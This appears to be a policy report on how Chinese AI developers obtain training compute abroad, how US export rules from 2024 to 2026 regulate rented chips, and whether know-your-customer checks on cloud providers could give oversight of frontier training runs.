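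ByteDance's American contracts were far larger. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle. It also reported that TikTok was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for access to OpenAI's models. The total bills are a poor measure of training, because Oracle also stores the data of TikTok's American users, and the payments to Microsoft were for running models that OpenAI had already trained.

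Tencent's reported deal with Oracle is the strongest evidence that Chinese developers use American clouds. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Tencent had leased about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) gives a five-year term and an advance payment of about 30 per cent. US rules allowed the lease when Tencent signed it.

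Tencent's executives said their new computing capacity would go first to training larger Hunyuan models. If they use Oracle's chips for that, all three claims about frontier training would be true, because Tencent would be renting American chips from an American company. Even a fifth of Oracle's chips, if they were in one place, would match the 20,000 that Alibaba reportedly supplies to Moonshot.

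But the reported price is puzzlingly low. Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips over five years is $70,000 per chip, or about $1.60 an hour. Aolani's cluster would cost nearly $70,000 per chip to build, so if Oracle is supplying Blackwells at a similar cost, the rent would leave almost nothing for electricity, buildings or staff. The chips may be cheaper models, or one of the reported numbers may be wrong. Patrizio (2026) points out in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* that neither company has confirmed the deal or identified the chips, which could come from AMD.

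No published account places a Chinese frontier training run on an American-owned cloud. Tencent does not disclose where it trained Hy4. But Martin Lau warned that Tencent's next model might take longer after the new US rule, which suggests that the company had been counting on foreign capacity for training.

### Machines that Chinese companies own abroad

A Chinese company can also buy machines through a foreign subsidiary instead of renting them. Suppose Lantern, the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou, sets up a company in Singapore, which buys 1,000 chips and installs them in a leased hall in Malaysia. The landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and Lantern's engineers run the machines. Lantern then trains abroad on hardware it owns, so the rental claim is false, and no cloud company is involved.

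ByteDance's contract in Norway is also in the name of a subsidiary, Singapore-based Spring, but Spring rents computing from Nscale, which owns and operates the chips. So a subsidiary's name on a contract doesn't show whether the developer owns the chips.

US law has made it much harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips abroad than to rent them. Since November 2023 the chip controls have applied to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the company itself is. Lantern's Singaporean company would have needed a licence for H100s, while a cloud company with a Singaporean parent could install the same chips nearby and rent them to Lantern. Subsidiaries could keep chips they had bought before the rule, and could buy weaker ones such as the H20 until the controls covered those too.

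Chinese companies also build their own data centres abroad. Malaysia's trade minister said in June 2024 that ByteDance planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) in an AI hub there, including larger data centres in Johor. Alibaba Cloud has its own sites in several Southeast Asian countries. Neither company publishes how many chips it owns at these sites or how it divides them between training and serving customers, so owned capacity abroad is even harder to measure than rented capacity.

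### Who are the landlords?

The table lists the main reported arrangements. The legal status in each case assumes that the landlord obtained its chips lawfully.

| User | Landlord and home country | Location | Chips | Stated purpose | Legal status when reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Unnamed, usually non-Chinese | Southeast Asia | Unknown | Training their latest models | Legal | Unnamed sources (Financial Times) |
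| ByteDance | Aolani, Singapore | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s planned | Research and development, serving customers | Legal, according to Nvidia | Unnamed sources (The Standard) |
| ByteDance | Nscale, UK | Norway and Iceland | 2,304 B200s in Norway, unknown in Iceland | Training and running models | Legal, now needs a licence | Loan agreement and press (Dina) |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | Osaka | Much of a stock of about 15,000 Blackwells | Not stated | Legal | Press report (Financial Times) |
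| Tencent | Nscale, UK | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s planned | Not stated | Needs a licence | Unnamed sources (AIAIAI.FYI) |
| Tencent | Oracle, US | Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | Training first, then inference | Legal | Unnamed sources (Dina) |
| Various Chinese companies | Megaspeed, Singapore | Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia | Disputed | Not stated | Rental legal, alleged diversion under criminal investigation | Government statements (Tang) |
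| Moonshot | Unnamed | Thailand | GB300s, number unknown | "Likely" training | Rental probably legal, purchase not | Official's post (Quartz) |

Of the five named providers, three are Asian (Aolani, Datasection and Megaspeed) and two are Western (Oracle and Nscale). Including Amazon and Microsoft would bring the Western total to four, but their involvement is limited to small purchases and access to finished models. None of the five is known to be Chinese-owned, though Megaspeed had a Chinese founder. Alibaba would be a Chinese provider abroad if the chips it reportedly supplies to Moonshot are outside the mainland.

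Counting chips instead of companies reverses the order. Western landlords have about 108,000 of the chips in the table, and Asian landlords have at most 51,000, excluding Megaspeed's disputed stock. But 100,000 of the Western chips come from Tencent's unconfirmed deal with Oracle. Without that deal, Asian landlords would supply up to 86 per cent of the remaining chips.

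## What do US rules now ask of data centres that serve Chinese companies?

For years, US export law controlled who could buy advanced chips but not who could rent them. The US government first tried to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but that plan stalled. It then attached conditions to the chips instead, and since November 2026 those conditions have applied to companies of any nationality that rent them out.

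### The 2024 plan to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large AI model. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), is based on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 because hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Joe Biden signed the second in October 2023, which added the requirement to report AI training.

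The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required cloud companies to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the service. They would also have had to identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it, and keep these records for two years after the account closed so that investigators could request them.

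The reporting duty covered only large models that could help with cyberattacks, and Commerce left the technical definition for later. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the highest estimate above for a Chinese training run, Moonshot's Kimi K3, is about a fifth of that. An American cloud company could therefore have hosted the training of a Chinese flagship model without having to report it.

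The plan would have covered American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resold their services. It would not have covered Aolani in Singapore or Datasection in Japan when they rented out their own machines. It would also have let Commerce restrict the accounts of particular foreigners or of customers in whole countries. Some commenters warned that the threat of such restrictions would drive business to clouds based outside the United States.

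Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order on customer identity remained in effect, but Commerce had not finalized the proposal by March 2025.

### What the H200 policy asks of Chinese buyers

The January 2026 licensing policy that made H200 sales to China possible makes the Chinese buyer responsible for checking customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to describe how the buyer will prevent military users, companies on US trade blacklists and other barred parties from using the chips, even remotely. The exporter must also list every planned remote customer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, China, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

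If Alibaba wanted H200s to rent to Moonshot, BIS would learn Moonshot's name before deciding on the licence. Under the 2024 plan, investigators would mostly have looked up a customer after something had gone wrong.

The policy also bars a buyer that rents out its H200s, and the customers that use them, from transferring the weights (the parameters) of a model trained on those chips to anyone not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights for anyone to download. The policy does not mention published weights, but publishing those of a model trained on rented H200s would break this condition if BIS read it literally.

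The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay orders in the United States or use factory capacity needed for them. The laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, though it may test a sample instead of every chip.

BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it depends heavily on Chinese companies to be honest about who uses machines inside China. The conditions have had little effect so far because few H200s have reached the mainland.

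### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

By 2026 some exporters were unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The requirement dates from 2023, but it had since become part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied. A licence is necessary whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners and to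 consider telling BIS about past violations.

Under the guidance, legitimate operators of data centres that were already running could keep using their chips until further notice. It also did not affect rentals.

### The licence requirement of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap on 19 November. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will give a Chinese company a "significant" amount of computing power. US export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as "knowledge", so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

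The US rules depend on where the customer is headquartered rather than where the machines are. The rule's text covers data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the new restrictions as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary Spring, which rents chips in Norway, therefore counts. The rule also covers indirect access, so Lantern, the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou, could not avoid it by renting through a Singaporean middleman.

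Before the rule was published, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it would prevent Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The published version is milder because BIS will consider each application on its merits. Renting chips abroad therefore remains legally easier than buying them, which still faces a presumption of denial.

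### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure US chip controls have used since 2023. That equals about 2,400 A100s, 760 H800s or H200s, 300 B200s or 200 B300s. Nscale runs 2,304 B200s for ByteDance in Norway, more than seven times the threshold. The 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would be nearly 120 times the threshold.

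A cluster just under the threshold is too small for the largest training runs but still useful for smaller ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take nearly 13 months on 760 H200s. The same chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's run of 2.8 million GPU-hours in about five months.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. A developer that rented 700 H200s at each of ten separate sites might stay under the threshold, and could use the chips for experiments or to serve users. If it connected the sites for one large training run, they would probably count as linked.

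### How the rule binds landlords that are not American

The 2024 plan applied only if the cloud company was American, whereas the November rule depends on the chips the company uses. US export law still applies to a controlled chip after it leaves the United States. It also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts usually fall outside US export law. The November rule removes this exception for the chips it covers, so a foreign-made server containing those chips is still subject to the rule.

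The rule also applies when a data centre operator changes how it uses chips it already has. If a Japanese company buys 2,000 B200s to serve Japanese carmakers and a year later decides to rent them all to Tencent, it needs a US licence first, even though nothing is shipped. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

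Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". A landlord in Tokyo or London has good reason to comply, because it must replace its chips every few years and losing access to Nvidia could cost it more than losing a Chinese tenant.

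### What a landlord has to check

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If Lantern signed the contract through a new Singapore office, the data centre operator would have to find out who owned the Singaporean company and where its ultimate parent was headquartered.

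A data centre must check more than a customer's identity when the customer relies on the exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show a user. BIS exempted these systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance because TikTok depends on recommendations.

But the same chips can train a language model. To rely on the exemption, a landlord would need to know both who ByteDance was and what it was running. Landlords that rent out whole servers usually leave the software to the customer, so they may have little evidence of what is running beyond the customer's word.

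### Five countries that now need licences

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted, and the commerce secretary can add other countries to the list.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if someone reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. These companies still need the separate licence to serve Chinese customers. Oracle could therefore install chips in Malaysia for a local bank without a licence, while Aolani would need one, and both would need a licence to serve Tencent.

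The table shows how the two requirements apply to new chips, assuming that each Chinese customer exceeds the threshold and isn't using the chips for recommendations.

| Arrangement | Licence because of the customer? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Aolani serves ByteDance in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Aolani serves a Malaysian bank in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Oracle serves Tencent in Malaysia | Yes | No, if the shipments are reported |
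| Nscale serves ByteDance in Norway | Yes | No |
| Datasection serves Tencent in Osaka | Yes | No |
| An American cloud serves a Chinese developer from Virginia | Apparently not | No |

The last row follows from the rule's reliance on exports. Chips that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia are not exported, so the new control does not appear to apply. The 2024 plan would have covered this case, but it would generally have required the cloud company to identify the customer rather than refuse to serve it.

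Under the rule, if a country's government tolerates evasion, the United States may also restrict imports from that country, require more licences for chips, or blacklist the people and companies involved.

### Does BIS have the power to control rentals?

The main legal difficulty is BIS's earlier position. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. On that view, a customer in Beijing who runs a program on a server in Singapore has not received an export, because no hardware or controlled software has gone to China.

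BIS has tried to keep its new rule compatible with that position. It regulates the movement of the chips and asks what they will be used for, which export law has long allowed, and it still does not treat the rental itself as an export. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to own the same chips abroad.

This argument is strong when a landlord buys new chips for a Chinese customer, because somebody has to ship them, but weaker when the chips are already installed. US regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS can argue that signing a Chinese tenant is a transfer. A landlord could reply that it is still the user of its own machines and is only selling a service, a position BIS accepted in 2009.

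The status of older contracts is also disputed. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about past deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Landlords that relied on the old position could face penalties if BIS treated some of those deployments as violations.

The government also made the rule in an unusual way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The rule took effect before the public could comment. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip public comment, so a legal challenge to the lack of consultation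 would probably be harder than one to the rule's scope.

Congress could settle the question of authority by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would amend the 2018 act so that BIS could control remote access to chips directly, as it controls exports. BIS could then require a licence for a rental even if the chip had never left the United States, which would cover the Virginia case.

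The bill also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The November rule controls access through chip shipments, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then. BIS would have had little reason to do this if it could already regulate access directly.

### Early responses

Chinese companies and the data centre companies that serve them reacted before anyone could test the rule in court. Tencent is leaving some of its prepaid computing contracts, Alibaba may cut its long-term computing target, and Nscale says it could replace its Chinese customers. These reactions show that the companies expect licences to be hard to get, even though BIS has promised to consider applications case by case.

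Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, so that BIS does not count the two groups together. It also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS could still change both and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The best-known enforcement case, the criminal investigation of Megaspeed, began before the rule and concerns whether chips physically went to China. The first real test of the new licence requirement will probably come after 17 February 2027, when data centres that already serve large Chinese customers must have a licence, stop serving them or risk losing access to new chips.

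## What does the Chinese record do to the case for checking cloud customers?

Researchers first proposed checking cloud customers so that governments would learn of large training runs early. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that supply computing power to check their customers, much as banks do. A frontier run needs thousands of chips in one cluster, few companies can supply that many, and few customers want them. The supplier already knows who these customers are, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars goes through its sales team. It also bills by the chip-hour, which is easy to convert into FLOP. It could therefore add up each customer's use without looking at any code or data, and cut off a customer that reached a threshold without passing the checks.

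Egan and Heim saw this as a more precise tool than export controls. The United States cannot take back a chip it has exported, but a cloud company can switch off a rented one at any time. They suggested an initial threshold of about the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which outsiders usually estimate at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the Chinese runs estimated above, only Kimi K3 might reach that. Egan and Heim expected the threshold to change, partly because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing.

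In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies not only keep records but also verify what large customers are doing and cut off those that break the rules. Software can often recognise a type of job from chip activity, network traffic or power use. In one experiment, it told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are messier than such experiments, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to false reports. A customer could also disguise a training run, though this would make it slower and more expensive.

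Both papers allowed that some developers might not rent from a Western cloud. Heim and colleagues list ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the world's largest compute providers, and write that a company should not escape oversight by calling its computing use internal. Egan and Heim thought that covering developers' own clusters would probably require a new executive order. Both papers warn that if one country acts alone, customers may move to clouds in other countries.

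The US government's 2024 proposal was much narrower, because it covered only American cloud companies and their resellers. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer* (2024) noted that no US ally had announced a similar requirement. The Chinese record is therefore a much bigger problem for this proposal than for the two papers.

### Which routes have a landlord who could check?

The table shows whether each of the three claims about frontier training holds for each way Chinese developers get computing power. Renting abroad has two rows because the provider's nationality matters.

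| Route | Rented? | Western landlord? | Western chips? | Who could verify the user | Which government could compel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned in China (DeepSeek's V3, ByteDance, Qwen) | No | No | Usually, but not at Huawei | Only the developer itself | China |
| Domestic cloud (Moonshot at Alibaba) | Yes | No | Usually | The cloud company | China; the US only through conditions on licensed chips |
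| State centre in China | Only for outside developers | No | Not in new centres, if they follow Beijing's ban | The state operator | China |
| Rented abroad from a Western company (Tencent at Oracle) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The landlord | The landlord's home country, the host country and the US |
| Rented abroad from an Asian company (ByteDance at Aolani) | Yes | No | Yes | The landlord | The landlord's home country, the host country, and the US through its chip rules |
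| Owned abroad through a subsidiary | No | No | Usually | The developer, or the chip seller at the time of sale | The host country, and the US when the chips are sold |

Western clouds can check Chinese developers only when those developers rent from a company like Oracle or Nscale. Tencent's reported lease from Oracle is by far the largest such deal, and neither company has confirmed it. Even if all 100,000 chips are Blackwells, they equal about 250,000 H100s, or about 9 per cent of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies had at home and abroad at the end of 2025. The clusters reported at Aolani and Datasection would add at most another 130,000, bringing the share to about 14 per cent. Chinese companies probably have about a third of their total computing power abroad, and public reports have identified only part of it. Even if every foreign provider checked its customers,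 the checks could not cover more than that third.

The claim about chips holds much more widely. American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, cites figures showing that chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. It presents this as evidence that American firms control computing capacity, but the total includes Nvidia chips that Alibaba owns and runs in China. The figures show that the US government has influence over who gets new chips. They don't show that American companies know who is using the chips already sold.

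Capacity owned by foreign subsidiaries is the hardest to measure. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many advanced chips exporters shipped to these subsidiaries in the year before the May 2026 guidance. Checks on cloud customers would miss these chips because nobody is renting them.

### Developers that own their machines

The most serious objection to customer checks is that China's largest developers do much of their training in their own data centres, where there is no cloud provider to check them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with its own data centre has an incentive to file false reports, and they suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections. Both could work in the United States, but an American inspector has no right to enter a ByteDance data centre in China.

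Governments could also ask companies about their clusters instead of their customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required any company with a very large cluster to report its existence and location, even if the company rented none of it out. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. China could copy this rule, but it would need a much lower threshold. The 20,000 Hopper chips that Alibaba reportedly supplies to Moonshot would reach at most a fifth of the American threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 cluster only a fiftieth.

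Heim and colleagues also mention a registry of chip sales and transfers, which would help find owned clusters. The registry would have large gaps in China, because smugglers probably brought in more than half of the American computing power there and would not register their sales.

### Could Beijing do the checking?

Alibaba is exactly the kind of cloud provider Egan and Heim had in mind. It knows who Moonshot is, can count the chip-hours Moonshot uses and can cut it off. But Alibaba answers to the Chinese government, which is a problem for Washington.

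Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens and companies to assist with intelligence work when told to. This could give Beijing a wider view of AI training than Washington could get from cloud companies. Beijing could question Alibaba about its own training and Moonshot's. It could presumably also ask ByteDance about clusters in Malaysia or Norway, since the duty applies to the company wherever its clusters are. No other government has such authority over developers on all the routes in the table.

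But the duty to answer questions under the National Intelligence Law helps only if an official already knows what to ask. Under Egan and Heim's reporting scheme, a cloud company would notice a customer nearing the threshold and act without waiting for a request.

Beijing does have other ways to find out. In its 2025 survey, it asked data centres how many chips they had, and it decides how many H200s each company may import. Officials who ration chips for training must have some idea of what each developer plans to train. They probably know more about hardware than about individual training runs, because a chip count doesn't show how a company uses its chips.

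Such information would help other countries only if Beijing shared it and they believed it. Heim and colleagues describe distrust on both sides. The United States also has surveillance powers, and in 2022 it used them to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Chinese and American developers could each reasonably fear that the other country's checkpoint would be used to steal their models.

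One possible solution is confidential computing, in which secure hardware lets a customer prove a particular fact about a job, such as how much computing a training run used, while keeping the data and model secret. But in 2024 nobody had fully tested this on real training runs, and it would not cover undeclared clusters.

Heim and colleagues also discuss a "club approach", in which only countries that oversee their own compute providers can buy the best chips. This would give Beijing a reason to cooperate if it wanted the chips badly enough. The US licensing policy of January 2026 applied a similar condition to individual companies, requiring Chinese buyers of H200s to check their remote users. Beijing then kept most of the approved chips out of the mainland, and Nvidia stopped shipping them. Access to H200s is evidently not enough to get China to oversee its compute providers, though access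 to Blackwells might be.

### Would tighter rules push training towards Huawei?

Restrictions can move training instead of stopping it. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access partly because they expected China to respond by building up its own computing or renting it elsewhere. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly warned that the Biden administration's plan to license chip exports worldwide could help create a rival set of chips, software and models, with China as the leading supplier. Washington never enforced that plan, so the prediction is untested.

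Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains how this could happen outside China. Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia would have to pay for the checks and would lose some customers, so some operators might decide that Chinese chips were less trouble. Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, adds that China has very few AI chips to export now, so this is a risk for later years.

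Inside China, the companies' behaviour since November 2026 fits the argument. Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei chips. However, Beijing was already pushing companies towards Chinese chips. FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) notes that the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres came days after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met, during a truce over export controls. So part of the move would have happened without the new rule.

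The usual reply is that Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. The corresponding figure for the United States is 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would be about 1 to 2 per cent as large.

This is a good answer to the fear that China will soon match America's total computing power, but a poor one to the fear that training will move to Huawei's chips. Will DePue estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Nvidia Blackwells to train. Even the low figure for Huawei's output is 25 times that, so a small share of it would be enough for a run of this size if the chips worked as well as Nvidia's. The deciding question is whether they do. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, while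 Huawei has successfully trained its own models on them.

How much training moves also depends on what a check leads to. A customer has little reason to leave if the provider only records its name, but a strong reason if it needs a licence that may be refused. Even record-keeping may drive some customers away, however. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries to those in the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

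### What partial coverage can catch

Customer checks may become more useful as training runs grow. Several Chinese companies can carry out a run of 10^25 FLOP in China, but hardly any could carry out one of 10^26. The cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia could finish a run of that size in a month. If the largest Chinese runs move to clusters like that one, they will use computers rented from an outside company, even though most Chinese computing does not.

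The presence of Blackwells in China weakens this argument. DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells that may have been in China, and smugglers have brought others into the country. A developer that could gather enough of them in one place would not need to rent abroad. Chinese chips could also close the gap, since Huawei's planned supernodes are much larger than its current ones.

Checks that miss most training can still produce useful information. Suppose Lantern, the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou, pre-trains a model on its own chips and then rents 1,000 B200s in Osaka for a month of post-training. The cloud provider would record Lantern's name and about 720,000 GPU-hours. An official who saw the record could guess that a new model was nearly ready, but would learn almost nothing about the much larger run in Hangzhou. A month without rentals in Osaka would not mean that Lantern had stopped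 training.

Lantern might also split a job between cloud providers so that none of them saw a large customer, much as bank customers divide a big deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard for a run well above today's largest, because it would take more than ten suppliers with large clusters. It would be easier for a run the size of V3, which needed only 2,048 chips. Moonshot's engineers reportedly linked servers in different data centres to train Kimi K3, so splitting a run between sites is possible, at least with some loss of speed.

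Enforcement matters as much as coverage. Egan and Heim note that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. The US government has a stronger threat against cloud providers that rely on Nvidia, because it can stop them from buying new chips. That threat works on Aolani or Datasection, but not on a Chinese provider that has already lost access to the best American chips.

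### The debate over rented chips in 2026

By 2026 the American debate had moved from watching Chinese customers to refusing them. The November rule, as Johnson quotes it, was intended to undermine Chinese companies' ability "to train advanced SI [super intelligence] models". Egan and Heim had wanted to check customers first to find out which were a risk, and then impose narrower limits.

Supporters of refusal argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip to a Chinese company and then let the company rent it. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomes the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Some supporters also argue that rented chips help Chinese developers catch up with American ones and take their customers.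 Nvidia, however, argues that access to American computing keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

Tan, writing six months before the rule, set out several reasons for caution:

- **Leverage.** Washington can cut off rented chips only once, so it may be better to keep the threat for a more dangerous moment.
- **Retaliation.** China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs, and restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 after Washington widened its controls.
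- **Intelligence.** US law lets agencies collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, so a Chinese customer who leaves takes that information away.
- **Scale.** Individual Chinese tenants may be too small to matter.

The leverage argument is partly out of date, since Washington has now acted. Washington still has some room to adjust, because BIS considers each application separately and could approve more or fewer. The intelligence argument applies mainly to American cloud providers such as Oracle. American agencies lose much less when ByteDance leaves a Singaporean company.

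Tan's example of a small tenant is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that rented about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia for financial and scientific AI. Tan writes that these chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. That may be true of the largest American models, but it is not true of Chinese ones. At 35 per cent utilisation, 2,300 Blackwells could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, 50 per cent more than V4-Pro took to train, so a single tenant of this size is worth checking.

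Tan also warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States. The November rule creates this incentive because it apparently does not cover data centres on American soil. Washington's rules therefore now require the least checking of Chinese tenants in the data centres over which it has the most authority.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, supports giving BIS clear authority over rented computing but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the act would also require more checks on customers. Tan suggests limiting the strictest checks to blacklisted companies, auditing customers who use more than a certain amount of computing,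 and requiring licence reviews only for clusters big enough to train a frontier model. This is close to what Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. It remains workable for clusters on American soil because the cloud provider, the machines and the government are all in the same country.
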